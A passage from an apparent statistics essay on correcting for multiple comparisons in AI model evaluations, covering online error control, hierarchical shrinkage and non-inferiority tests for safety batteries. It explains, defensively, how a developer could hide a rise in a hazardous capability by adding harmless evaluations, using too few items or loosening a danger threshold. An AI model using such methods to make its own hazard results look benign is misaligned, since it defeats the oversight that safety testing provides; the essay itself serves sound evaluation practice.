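Few AI evaluations report both kinds of correction. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, studied whether language models explain people's successes and failures differently depending on nationality, race, religion and gender. A model might, for example, put one person's exam result down to ability and another's to luck. For the part of the study that presented one person at a time, the paper includes counts from three models in nine families of 240 to 600 tests. Added together, they come to 2,940 tests:

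| Method | Positive results | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2,412 | 82% |
| BH | 2,391 | 81% |
| Holm | 2,015 | 69% |

BH removes only 21 results because its limit is about 0.04 when four-fifths of the tests are positive. Holm removes 397, or 376 more. If the p-values are valid, most of those 376 were probably real effects. Even if all 549 results that failed BH came from true null hypotheses, a limit of 0.04 would let through only about 23 false positives on average.

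However, a positive result here is not necessarily evidence of bias. Each comparison tests whether a model favours internal causes (effort and ability) or external ones (luck and difficulty) for one group. A model that attributed everyone's success to effort would be positive on every test about success, yet treat all groups alike. Raj and colleagues use BH for their main claims and Holm as a check, and give more weight to the size and consistency of the effects than to p-values alone.

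Correcting for FWER can also require more computation than BH when p-values come from shuffling the data. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 series of statements, each running from a less to a more desirable outcome, and tested whether a statement's position in its series predicted a model's choices. They applied BH to the 100 tests for each of 16 model configurations, and about 95% passed. They did not report an FWER correction, which would have been difficult with their method. They calculated each p-value by shuffling the positions 200 times, which cannot support a p-value much below 0.005. Holm's limit for the smallest of 100 p-values is 0.0005, so Holm's method would need about 2,000 shuffles. Under BH, a p-value of 0.005 can pass if at least ten tests reach it.

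Their results also show that a count of significant tests is a poor measure of an effect's strength. One base model passed 99% of its tests, but in 90% of the more detailed comparisons its preference fell at least once as the outcomes improved.

### A battery that never closes

BH needs all the p-values at once, but a platform battery produces them over months or years. Suppose a team reports the five safety differences above, then tests five more candidates on the same two evaluations and gets ten large p-values. If it reruns BH on all 20 results, only two of the original five pass, so the team would have to withdraw three findings even though the models have not changed.

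Online testing methods avoid this because the analyst decides each test when its result arrives, without knowing how many more will follow, and does not revise the decision later. Robertson and colleagues give the example of technology companies that run tens of thousands of website experiments a year and want to act on each one promptly.

The simplest online method, alpha-spending, divides an error budget of 5% among all future tests. The team might give half of it to the first test, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The limits never add up to more than 5%, so the method controls the FWER however the tests depend on one another, but the limits shrink towards zero as the team runs more tests.

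Dean Foster and Robert Stine's alpha-investing (2008) lets a team earn some of the budget back. The budget W changes with each test t as follows:

W(t) = W(t − 1) − φ + R × ψ

Each test uses up an amount φ of the team's error budget. R is 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise, and a positive result adds ψ to the budget. This addition makes sense under the FDR because each new finding lengthens the list, which can then contain more false positives without exceeding the same share. The FWER does not allow more false positives as the list grows.

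LORD, a later method, sets out how a team spends its rewards. In the improved version, LORD++, the limit for test t is

w₀γ(t) + (0.05 − w₀)γ(t − τ₁) + 0.05 × [γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …]

Here w₀ is the starting budget, τ₁, τ₂, … are the positions of the positive results so far, and γ is a decreasing schedule that adds up to 1. The first positive result adds 0.05 − w₀ to the budget, and each later one adds 0.05. The team spreads each addition over the following tests according to the same schedule.

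Suppose six candidates arrive one at a time, and the team gives each an independent safety test. It starts with w₀ = 0.025 and uses the halving schedule (½, ¼, ⅛, …):

| Candidate | p-value | Alpha-spending limit | LORD++ limit | Positive under LORD++? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 | No |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0063 | 0.0156 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0031 | 0.0328 | No |
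| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0016 | 0.0164 | No |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.0008 | 0.0082 | No |

For candidate 4, the limit is 0.025/16 + 0.025/4 + 0.05/2, or about 0.033. The six LORD++ limits add up to 0.092. Dividing that sum by the two findings gives an estimated false share of 4.6%, and BH uses the same kind of estimate.

Alpha-spending finds only candidate 2, and LORD++ finds candidates 2 and 3. If the team had waited for all six results and used BH, it would have found four. The order also matters, because candidate 5, with a p-value of 0.024, would have passed if it had arrived before candidate 4. Halving is convenient for an example but uses up the budget quickly, so real applications use a schedule that declines more slowly.

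SAFFRON uses none of its budget on tests with fairly small p-values, for instance those up to 0.5, but has to start with smaller limits. In the simulations of 1,000 tests, it had more power than LORD++ when more than 5% of the effects were real, and more than BH when over half were.

A shared control weakens the case for both LORD and SAFFRON. It creates positive dependence between tests, and *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* (Zehetmayer, Posch and König, 2021) points out that neither method had been proved to control the FDR under that dependence. The paper uses an older method, LOND, for which a proof exists. LOND multiplies each planned limit by one plus the number of positive results so far.

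### What the platform-trial simulations found

The evidence on how online methods perform in small batteries comes from medicine. *Online error control for platform trials* (Robertson, Wason and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations of trials with 5 to 20 treatments and one shared control, in which each treatment was compared only with control patients from the same period. With 20 treatments and no real effects, uncorrected testing gave at least one false positive in up to 40% of trials. The online methods stayed at or below the target error rate of 2.5%, except for SAFFRON at about 3%.

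When only one treatment worked, every online FDR method except LOND generally had less power to detect it than Bonferroni did. Online methods did better when many treatments worked, especially if the effective ones came early and their detection added to the error budget for later tests. They also had an advantage when investigators planned for many more treatments than they eventually tested, because Bonferroni divides the error budget by the planned maximum.

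Robertson and colleagues also applied the methods to STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer platform trial that opened in 2005. Its first seven comparisons had p-values of 0.450, 0.006, 0.022, 0.847, 0.130, 0.001 and 0.266. With a 5% target and a planned maximum of 20 treatments, the results were:

| Method | Positive results | Limit for the eighth treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 0.0500 |
| Bonferroni | 1 | 0.0025 |
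| LOND | 1 | 0.0050 |
| LORD | 0 | 0.0002 |
| SAFFRON | 2 | 0.0165 |
| BatchPRDS | 2 | 0.0057 |

LORD missed even the treatment with a p-value of 0.001. BatchPRDS runs a version of BH on each group of treatments that finish together. In the simulations with groups of five, its power was similar to or better than LOND's in most scenarios, and it kept the FWER at or below 2.5%. BatchPRDS would suit a developer who tests five candidates per release cycle, but its guarantee requires independence between groups. Reusing the same items and control answers in every cycle would violate that condition, even if the old answers were still a fair comparison.

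A team that wants FWER control in a continuing battery can use ADDIS-spending, which doesn't count tests with very small or very large p-values against the allowed error rate. With the usual thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the p-value for a true null hypothesis has a 60% chance of falling in between, so the method multiplies every limit by 0.6 and moves down the schedule only after a result in that range. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) extends the method to trials with interim looks. In its example with three treatments, the limits start at 0.020, 0.007 and 0.003. If the first two treatments stop early with clear results, the limit for the third rises to 0.020, minus whatever the third has already used on its own interim looks.

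The proof assumes independent tests, so Yao and colleagues checked the method by simulating 20 treatments with a shared control. The FWER stayed between 3.8% and 4.9% with the usual thresholds. With more extreme settings and all treatments running at the same time, it rose as high as 8.7%. A team should simulate its own battery before relying on the method.

The gain in power also depends on how many effects are real. In trials of 15 treatments with one interim look, when a fifth of the treatments worked, the new method found 50.5% of the effective ones, compared with 57.9% for a Bonferroni correction adapted to interim looks. When four-fifths worked, the new method found 65.3% and the Bonferroni correction found 58.6%. The Bonferroni correction had an advantage because it used the exact number of treatments, which a developer who keeps producing new models will not know in advance.

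### When the budget runs low

After a long series of negative results, an online method may set a very low significance threshold for the next test. LORD's threshold for the eighth STAMPEDE treatment was 0.0002. At that threshold, a 400-item coding evaluation that would detect a 6.3-point difference 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only about 19% of the time. In a safety battery, the newest model would then get the weakest test, even though it may also be the most capable.

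Ramdas and colleagues named this problem "alpha-death" in 2017. They also described "piggybacking", in which a run of easy discoveries allows careless tests later. This is the online version of the dilution problem, since a series of obvious coding improvements could let a doubtful safety claim pass. Separate error budgets for safety and capability prevent this, but the safety budget may then run out sooner. Ramdas and colleagues proposed gradually reducing the weight of old tests in the error rate, so that it describes recent decisions instead of the whole history.

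A team can also start a new budget for each release cycle. This is reasonable if each cycle ends in its own decision, but the guarantee then covers only one cycle, and the chance of a false finding in at least one cycle grows with every new one. The team should set the renewal dates in advance, because the budget doesn't control false findings if the team can renew it whenever a looser limit would help a favourite candidate.

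## The case for one statistical model instead of many tests

Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg and the online methods change how strong the evidence for each measured difference must be, but not the difference itself. Candidate A's lead in coding stays at 5 points whether or not it passes the test. Supporters of hierarchical statistical models would change the estimate too. If A hardly differs from the released version on the other three evaluations, they would attribute part of the 5 points to chance and report a smaller lead.

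Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue for this approach in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. They rarely believe that a true difference is exactly zero, so they worry less about rejecting a true null hypothesis than about getting the sign of a difference wrong (a Type S error) or badly misjudging its size (a Type M error). In their view, multiple comparisons cause trouble because analysts estimate each effect as if they knew nothing about the others. An analyst who estimates all the effects together gets better estimates and usually needs no separate correction.

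### The two-level model

The simplest version has two lines:

y_j ~ N(θ_j, s_j²)

θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here y_j is the observed difference between candidate A and the released version on evaluation j, s_j is its standard error, and θ_j is the true difference over the whole pool of possible items. The notation ~ N(a, b) means "comes from a normal distribution with mean a and variance b". The first line is the assumption behind an ordinary test. The second adds the assumption that the true differences on the four evaluations vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ.

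If τ is zero, A's true advantage is the same everywhere, and the team should report the average for every evaluation. If τ is huge, a score on one evaluation reveals nothing about another, and the team should keep the four separate. In between, the best estimate of θ_j is a compromise:

w_j × y_j + (1 − w_j) × μ, where w_j = τ² / (τ² + s_j²)

Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. A noisy evaluation has a large s_j and therefore a small weight w_j, so its estimate moves further towards the mean.

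Suppose A's differences are those in the table, where a positive number is always an improvement. Each has a standard error of 2.2 points, and their average is 1.0. If τ is also 2.2 points, every weight is one half, so each estimate moves halfway to the average.

| Evaluation | Observed difference | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Maths | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Refusals | 0.0 | 0.5 |
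| Misuse | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The 95% interval for coding ran from 0.6 to 9.4 points. After shrinkage, it runs from −0.4 to 6.4 if we account for uncertainty in μ but treat τ as known. A Bonferroni interval for four comparisons would run from −0.6 to 10.6. Both adjusted intervals include zero, but the Bonferroni interval is still centred at 5 and is about 60% wider than the shrunken one.

In practice, the team has to estimate τ from the same scores, and four evaluations are too few to estimate it well. The scatter in the table is compatible with any τ from 0 to about 11 points, and the coding estimate rises from 1.0 to 4.8 over that range. A Bayesian analysis averages over the possible values of τ, starting from a prior distribution, which is the plausibility the analyst assigns to each value before seeing the scores. With so few evaluations, the choice of prior can noticeably change the result.

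### How much correction shrinkage provides

Gelman and colleagues illustrate the method with eight experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, which Donald Rubin analysed together in 1981. The largest estimated gain at any school was 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The eight estimates varied little more than they would by chance, so the hierarchical model reduced that estimate to 11 points and put the other seven schools between 5 and 10.

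They then simulated 1,000 sets of eight schools and compared every pair of schools in each set:

| Standard deviation of true effects | Analysis | Pairs declared different | Share with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate tests | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate tests | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller effects, separate tests flagged at least one difference in 47% of the simulations, and the hierarchical model did so in 5%. Shrinkage therefore acted as a correction, but it also reduced the number of correct findings. With the larger effects, separate tests produced about ten correct findings per 100 pairs and the hierarchical model about three. A Bonferroni correction would have lost more correct findings. A calculation from the same standard errors suggests that it would have flagged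 about 0.4% of pairs as different with the smaller effects and 1.6% with the larger.

These conditions favour the hierarchical model because the simulated effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. A battery in which one comparison has a large effect and the other 19 have none would be a harder test.

When true effects vary a lot, a hierarchical model hardly shrinks the estimates. Gelman and colleagues compared average maths scores across US states and found more clear differences with a hierarchical model than with an FDR correction. Part of the gain may come from their looser cut-off. They declared a difference when at least 95% of their simulated values favoured one state, roughly equivalent to a two-sided test at the 10% level.

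### Borrowing across diseases

Basket trials often have only a few patients with each disease. A hierarchical model uses the results in one disease to help estimate the response rate in another, which statisticians call borrowing. They usually justify this on the grounds that all the patients have the mutation that the drug targets. The method is the same as before, except that the second level describes the log-odds of a response, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a response rate p cannot fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

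*A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed five groups from the 2015 vemurafenib trial. The last column shows a more flexible model, explained below.

| Disease | Patients | Observed response rate | Hierarchical model | Exchangeable–nonexchangeable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 20 | 40% | 36% | 38% |
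| Two rare histiocyte disorders | 18 | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Thyroid cancer | 7 | 29% | 27% | 29% |
| Bile duct cancer | 8 | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 0% | 10% | 6% |

Most accounts give 42% for lung cancer, which fits eight responses among 19 patients instead of 20.

Borrowing information across cancer types made the thyroid estimate more precise, reducing its standard deviation from 16 to 13 percentage points. But it raised the estimated colorectal response rate to 10%, even though none of the ten colorectal patients had responded. The trial treated a response rate of 15% as the mark of an inactive drug. The probability that the colorectal rate exceeded 15% was under 1% when that group was analyzed on its own, but 26% in the hierarchical model.

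Later results supported the hierarchical model more than this suggests. According to *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC*, about 37% of a larger group of 62 lung cancer patients, which probably includes the first 20, responded to vemurafenib. The hierarchical estimate was 36%. In another study of the drug in colorectal cancer, 5% of 21 patients responded, about halfway between the separate estimate and the hierarchical one.

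The simulations are more worrying. Daniells and colleagues simulated five groups of 13 patients, one for each disease, and set the cut-off so that each disease had a 10% chance of a false positive when the drug worked in none of them. When the drug worked in four of the five, the hierarchical model gave a false positive for the fifth 42% of the time, because the four successes raised its estimate of the drug's effect there.

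### Letting a basket leave the group

Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn objected in 2013 that a trial with only a few subgroups has too little information to show whether borrowing is appropriate. The four-evaluation example has the same weakness, since its scores were not enough to estimate τ precisely.

In 2016, Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed the exchangeable–nonexchangeable model, which gives each disease a prior probability, often 50%, of belonging to a group of exchangeable diseases. Diseases are exchangeable if nobody has a reason, before seeing the results, to expect a larger effect in one than in another. If a disease belongs to the group, its log-odds come from the shared distribution N(μ, τ²). If not, they come from a separate distribution with its own mean and variance, and the other diseases' results don't affect its estimate. The final estimate averages over both possibilities.

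In the vemurafenib data, this reduced the colorectal estimate from 10% to 6% and the probability that the rate exceeded 15% from 26% to 11%. But the results barely identified colorectal cancer as the exception. Its probability of belonging to the common group stayed at 50%, the highest of the five diseases, while lung cancer's fell to 36%. In the simulation with one failure among four successes, the false positive rate fell from 42% to 16%. With the trial's actual, unequal group sizes, the false positive rate was 28%.

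Daniells and colleagues went further and excluded any disease whose response rate was too far from all the others before any borrowing. With groups of 13 patients, the strictest version kept false positives at about 11% or less, which removed most of the risk from borrowing. But it also removed most of the gain. When the drug worked in all five diseases, power rose only from 88.0% to 89.8%, compared with 92.2% under the ordinary exchangeable–nonexchangeable model.

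The estimate for an excluded disease also depends on assumptions. Under a looser exclusion rule, the estimate for colorectal cancer used no information from the other diseases, but it was still 6% because its own prior was centred at 35%. A team that gives an AI model ten hazardous tasks and sees no successes would face the same problem, since ten failures may not outweigh the prior.

### A hazardous skill that rises alone

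None of these simulations used AI scores, so their error rates don't carry over to a battery, but the arithmetic of shrinkage is the same. The danger in the trial was that successes would make a failure look better, whereas the greater danger in a safety battery is that the other results will make a rise in one hazardous skill look smaller. The trial simulations include a similar case, in which the drug worked only in the smallest group, of seven patients. The hierarchical model detected the effect 64% of the time, compared with about 69–70% for the other methods, including separate analysis.

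Suppose a team gives a candidate model four agent evaluations with 40 tasks each, one on writing attack software and three on office work. The candidate's score rises by 20 points on attack software and changes by +4, −1 and −3 points on the others, each with a standard error of about 7. The average change is 5 points, and the scatter suggests that the true changes have a standard deviation (τ) of about 7.7. Shrinkage toward the average reduces the estimated rise on attack software from 20 points to 13. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any rise of 15 points or more, it would have to add them under the original estimate but not under the shrunken one.

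The problem gets worse as a team adds harmless evaluations. With eight more, four where scores rise by 7 points and four where they fall by 7, the estimated rise on attack software falls to about 7 points. A developer could therefore make a dangerous increase look small by adding harmless evaluations, much as adding evaluations can hide regressions under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Candidate A's results had the same flaw. Its misuse score got worse by 2 points, and shrinkage reduced the estimated drop to half a point, largely because A had improved at coding. Better coding isn't evidence that A resists misuse, and may even be evidence against it.

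Gelman and colleagues consider pooling natural when all the estimates concern the same phenomenon, and warn that outcomes from very different domains need a more complex model. By that standard, a team could reasonably pool five tests of writing attack software, each in a different programming language, but should not pool them with tests of biology protocols just because both involve hazards.

Pooling can be wrong even within one hazard domain. If the developer trained the candidate on material for only one of the five tests, the five are no longer exchangeable, and the statistical model should at least include the training as a predictor. Pooling is also hard to defend when one skill is enough to cause serious harm. If an attack has four easy steps and one hard one, an AI model that has newly learned the hard step is dangerous regardless of the average over all five.

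Pooling the five candidates on a single evaluation is easier to justify, especially if they are checkpoints from one training run. When several candidates are equally good, the one with the best score leads only by luck, and pooling would correct much of that lead. But it would not remove a chance error in the released version's score, because that error shifts all five candidates' comparisons with the released version in the same way.

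A team also has to decide whether to pool the candidate's differences from the released version, or to pool the candidate's scores and the control's scores separately and then subtract. The choice can change the result a lot. In one case study in *Bayesian modelling strategies for borrowing of information in randomised basket trials*, the probability that a treatment effect exceeded 3 units was 62% without borrowing, 85% when the analysts borrowed information about the average outcome in each arm, and 40% when they borrowed information about the differences.

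A team that pools hazard scores should therefore publish the unpooled estimates beside the pooled ones, and investigate if either looks alarming. It can also show how much its conclusion depends on borrowing information from other tests. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) describes a tipping-point analysis, which finds how much prior weight the rest of the trial must be given for the results to establish that a treatment works in a subgroup. For a safety claim, the team would report how much weight the other tests must be given before a rise in one of them stops being a concern. If a small weight is enough, the rise was weakly supported anyway, but if a large weight is needed, the reassurance comes mainly from the assumption that the tests are alike.

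### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built software for hierarchical analysis of evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the software on models that are now old. The analysis reflects the layers in the data: repeated attempts at an item, items within a benchmark, and benchmarks within a domain such as coding.

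In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all the items gives about 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning items. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. A plain average of the two domain scores would also have fixed the imbalance, so the model's main benefit is an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

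In another example, four AI models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, ten times. On most tasks, an AI model either passed all ten attempts or failed all ten. A beta-binomial statistical model, which allows for such extreme results, predicted the scores better than an ordinary binomial one. With results like these, a team that counted ten attempts at one task as ten independent results would badly overstate its evidence.

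A single model reduces false positives only if it has a second level that shrinks the estimates. Without one, it gives the same 20 estimates as 20 separate tests, with the same false positives. Estimating all the parameters simultaneously, the reason Luettgau and colleagues give for not adjusting for multiple comparisons, is therefore not sufficient. The protection comes from shrinkage, so it depends on τ and its prior. In the Claude example, the prior gives a 95% probability that domains vary by less than about 0.2 in log-odds, or 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. Thousands of items easily outweighed this prior, but 20 items might not. Luettgau and colleagues recommend first simulating data from the prior to check that it is reasonable. They also argue that an explicit prior can at least be criticized.

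To compare two AI models, they take the narrowest interval that contains 95% of the probability for each model's score, and call the models different if the intervals don't overlap. This is much stricter than an ordinary test. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, it corresponds to a p-value below about 0.006, so some of the protection against false positives comes from this stricter cut-off.

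The other rule is unsafe for hazard testing because a developer could get a finding of "no change" by testing too little. Under this rule, two AI models count as equivalent if the interval for one model's score lies entirely inside the interval for the other's. Suppose one model passes 10 of 20 tasks, with an interval of roughly 30% to 70%, and another passes 240 of 400, with an interval of 55% to 65%. They would count as equivalent even though their true scores could easily differ by 20 points.

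*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* uses the same software to compare four ways of measuring uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps changed a quarter as much with the amount of data as estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This stability is useful when each task is expensive to run. But strong shrinkage makes estimates stable whether or not they are right, so stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

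### NIST's statistical models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), for which NIST ran 22 models on three benchmarks, recommends a related method, the generalised linear mixed model. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A team therefore has to say which of the two it means before anyone can judge whether a finding is false.

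For generalised accuracy, the mixed model gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions about the data. It also showed where the noise came from. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question varied more on the fallacies, so more attempts per question would help most there. Performance varied more from question to question on the tables, where adding questions would help most.

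This kind of model does not necessarily replace a correction for multiple comparisons. NIST's analysis assumes that question difficulties come from a common distribution, which shrinks the difficulties towards their average but doesn't shrink the differences between AI models. Mandujano Reyes's mixed model also handled six AI models at once, and the 15 pairwise comparisons still needed a correction. Before a team drops the correction, it should check that its statistical model shrinks the differences it wants to report.

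### Checking error rates by simulation

A hierarchical model's 95% intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time on average, over effects that follow the assumed distributions. For an evaluation that differs from the rest, they may miss it far more often. The model therefore doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of true null hypotheses will produce a false positive, and the rate can be much higher, as the 42% in the basket trial simulations shows.

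Many Bayesian statisticians accept that a method should also perform well in repeated use, and simulation is the practical way to check this. Arawjo kept to conventional frequentist methods in evalstats, but acknowledged that one of the intervals the package recommends was evidence for Bayesian methods.

For a battery, the team would simulate item scores with realistic sample sizes and a shared control, run the planned analysis on them, and repeat both steps several thousand times. One scenario should have no true differences. Another should have large capability gains and no change in safety, to show how often the gains create false safety findings or hide real ones. In a third, one hazardous skill should improve while everything else stays the same. If the hierarchical model misses that improvement more often than a separate test would, the team should analyse the skill separately.

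## The case for guarding against missed hazards first

Supporters of the last of the five positions would design a safety battery to limit missed hazards, and would deal with false alarms afterwards. If a developer wrongly concludes that a candidate has become more dangerous, it loses some time on extra tests or unneeded safeguards. Missing a real increase in danger is worse, because the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs and may not be able to undo the harm.

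Rothman objected that researchers trade one kind of error for the other without estimating how harmful each would be. Even a crude estimate greatly changes when a developer should act. If missing a hazard is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a developer should act whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 1%. Ordinary correction doesn't account for the difference in harm, and it makes every real increase harder to detect.

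### Acting on any alarm

Suppose a battery has ten hazard evaluations, where a higher score means a more dangerous model. The team tests each for a rise over the released version at a one-sided 5% level, and adds safeguards if any of the ten is significant. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Bonferroni would reduce that chance to 5%, but it would also cut the power of a test that had 80% power to about 46%.

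A team could leave the tests uncorrected and accept the false alarms, which is reasonable if an alarm only leads to a quick second look. The more serious problem is that people may take a lack of alarms as evidence of safety. With scores as variable as those in the coding example, a 400-item evaluation detects a true rise of 6 points about 85% of the time, and a 50-item evaluation only about 25% of the time. So a developer who uses fewer items gets fewer alarms, and a model can look safe because its evaluations were too small to reliably detect a hazard.

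### Ruling out a margin

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof the other way round. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate is unacceptably worse than the control, and the team has to reject that hypothesis before it can call the candidate acceptable. "Unacceptably" needs a number, called the non-inferiority margin, which is the smallest rise that the team would refuse to accept. If the margin is M, the observed rise is d and its standard error is s, the team clears the candidate when

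d + 1.645 × s < M

The left-hand side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. A false positive in this test means declaring a dangerous candidate acceptable, so the 5% level now limits the chance of missing a hazard. A small evaluation produces a wide interval and usually fails to clear the candidate, so testing less no longer makes a candidate more likely to pass.

The table shows four possible results on a misuse evaluation with a margin of 5 points. A 90% interval leaves 5% in each tail, so it matches two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

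| Items | Observed rise | 90% interval | Significant rise? | 5-point rise ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | −3.1 to 4.1 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 2.0 | −1.6 to 5.6 | No | No |
| 400 | 6.0 | 2.4 to 9.6 | Yes | No |
| 4,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 to 3.1 | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the dangerous one because a report would probably describe it as "no significant difference", although the data are compatible with a rise of 5.6 points. CESAR's stopping boundaries have a similar weakness, since staying in the study does not show that a tool is good enough. In the fourth row, the opposite case, the candidate is almost certainly a little worse, but by less than the team has said it would accept.

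An equivalence test has both a lower and an upper margin. Drug regulators use one to decide whether two versions of a medicine behave alike, and they usually require the ratio between them to be between 80% and 125%. An AI team would need an equivalence test to use one version's safety results in place of another's, because a score that is too low would be as misleading as one that is too high. A team that only wants to show that a candidate is no more dangerous than the released version needs just the upper margin.

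The margin should be based on the harm the team wants to prevent, and it is often too small for the evaluation to test reliably. If the released version complies with 1% of dangerous requests, a 5-point margin would allow a sixfold increase. Even if the new version has the same 1% rate, an evaluation with 400 items can reliably rule out only a rise of about 2 points or more, to 3% or higher. A team that can't accept a threefold increase needs more items.

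Developers also need to set the margin before they see the results. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, accuses Anthropic of making one of its danger thresholds harder to reach. The threshold used to concern models that significantly help people develop novel biological or chemical weapons, but now concerns models that can replace scarce, world-leading experts. According to the commentary, Anthropic described this as a revision in its policy document but as a clarification in the system card. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but making a danger threshold harder to reach can turn a failed clearance into a successful one with no change in the model.

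### Requiring every test to clear the model

Now suppose the team calls a candidate acceptable only if all ten tests rule out their margins. As with a claim that a candidate improves on every evaluation, each test can run at the full 5% level, and the chance of wrongly clearing an unacceptable candidate is still at most 5%. The proof is short:

1. If the candidate is unacceptable, its true rise on at least one hazard is as large as the margin or larger. Call that hazard k.
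2. The team clears the candidate only if all ten tests clear it, including the test for k.
3. The chance that all ten clear it therefore can't exceed the chance that the test for k does.
4. That test wrongly clears the candidate at most 5% of the time.

The argument holds for any number of tests, whether or not they are independent. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The any-alarm rule is the opposite, a union–intersection test. *Familial inference* (2022) credits the first to Roger Berger in 1982 and the second to S. N. Roy in 1953.

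The tests do not all have to use the same significance level. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) explains that the level of the whole procedure is the largest level among its parts. A team could test biological hazards at 1% and everything else at 5%. A candidate with an unacceptable rise in biological hazard would then pass at most 1% of the time.

The real risk is often well below the limit. If two independent hazards are both exactly at their margins, the candidate passes both tests only 0.25% of the time. In equivalence testing, statisticians can sometimes take advantage of this by using a looser level for each test. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) describes a case with two outcomes in which testing each at about 7.9% keeps the overall risk at 5%. A safety team with one-sided margins can't count on the same gain. A candidate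 might be so much safer than the released version on one hazard that it is sure to pass that test, but be exactly at the margin on the other. The overall risk is then the full level of the second test.

The proof covers only one candidate. If a developer has five candidates, all unacceptable, and will release any that passes, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 25%. The risk also grows when a developer retrains a failed candidate and keeps testing until a version passes. Each extra candidate or attempt is another chance for an unacceptable one to pass, so the developer should divide the 5% among them.

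Most release decisions mix both kinds of rule. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to adopt a change after a randomised experiment. At least one measure of success must improve significantly, and the test must show that no "guardrail" measure has worsened by more than its set margin. No measure may get significantly worse, and the experiment must pass quality checks.

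This approach also works for the 20-comparison example. For one candidate, the two capability evaluations would be the measures of success and the two safety evaluations would be the guardrails. An improvement in either capability is enough, so the team tests each at 2.5%. The candidate must pass both safety tests, so the team runs each at 5%. A Bonferroni correction across all four would test each at 1.25%, needlessly making it harder to clear a safe candidate.

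### The price of a full clearance

Requiring a model to pass every test protects against missed hazards but fails many acceptable models. If each of ten independent tests has 90% power to clear a model that hasn't changed, all ten clear it only 35% of the time (0.9^10). With 80% power, the figure is under 11%. These rates would be much higher only if the tests were strongly correlated.

Schultzberg and colleagues' remedy is to correct the power of each test instead of its significance level. To clear an acceptable model at least 90% of the time, the team divides the 10% chance of failure by ten and designs each test for 99% power. By Miller's formula for the number of items, with a one-sided 5% level, each test then needs more items by a factor of

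(1.645 + 2.326)² / (1.645 + 1.282)² ≈ 1.8

So an evaluation of 400 items would need about 740, and ten such evaluations would need about 3,400 more items. A team that can't get them has to accept wider margins. With scores as variable as those in the coding example, 400 items give 90% power for a margin of 6.5 points, but 99% power only for a margin of 8.8 points.

This burden falls on developers of safe models, who have to delay a release or pay for more testing. Supporters would answer that developers can usually write more items, while nobody can withdraw a dangerous ability from people who have already used it. That argument is convincing for automated tests with cheap items, but much less so for studies with human participants.

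### A trial too small to clear anything

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a non-significant result can establish. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

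The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the p-value was 0.759. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result does not prove that people got no help from the AI, because the AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

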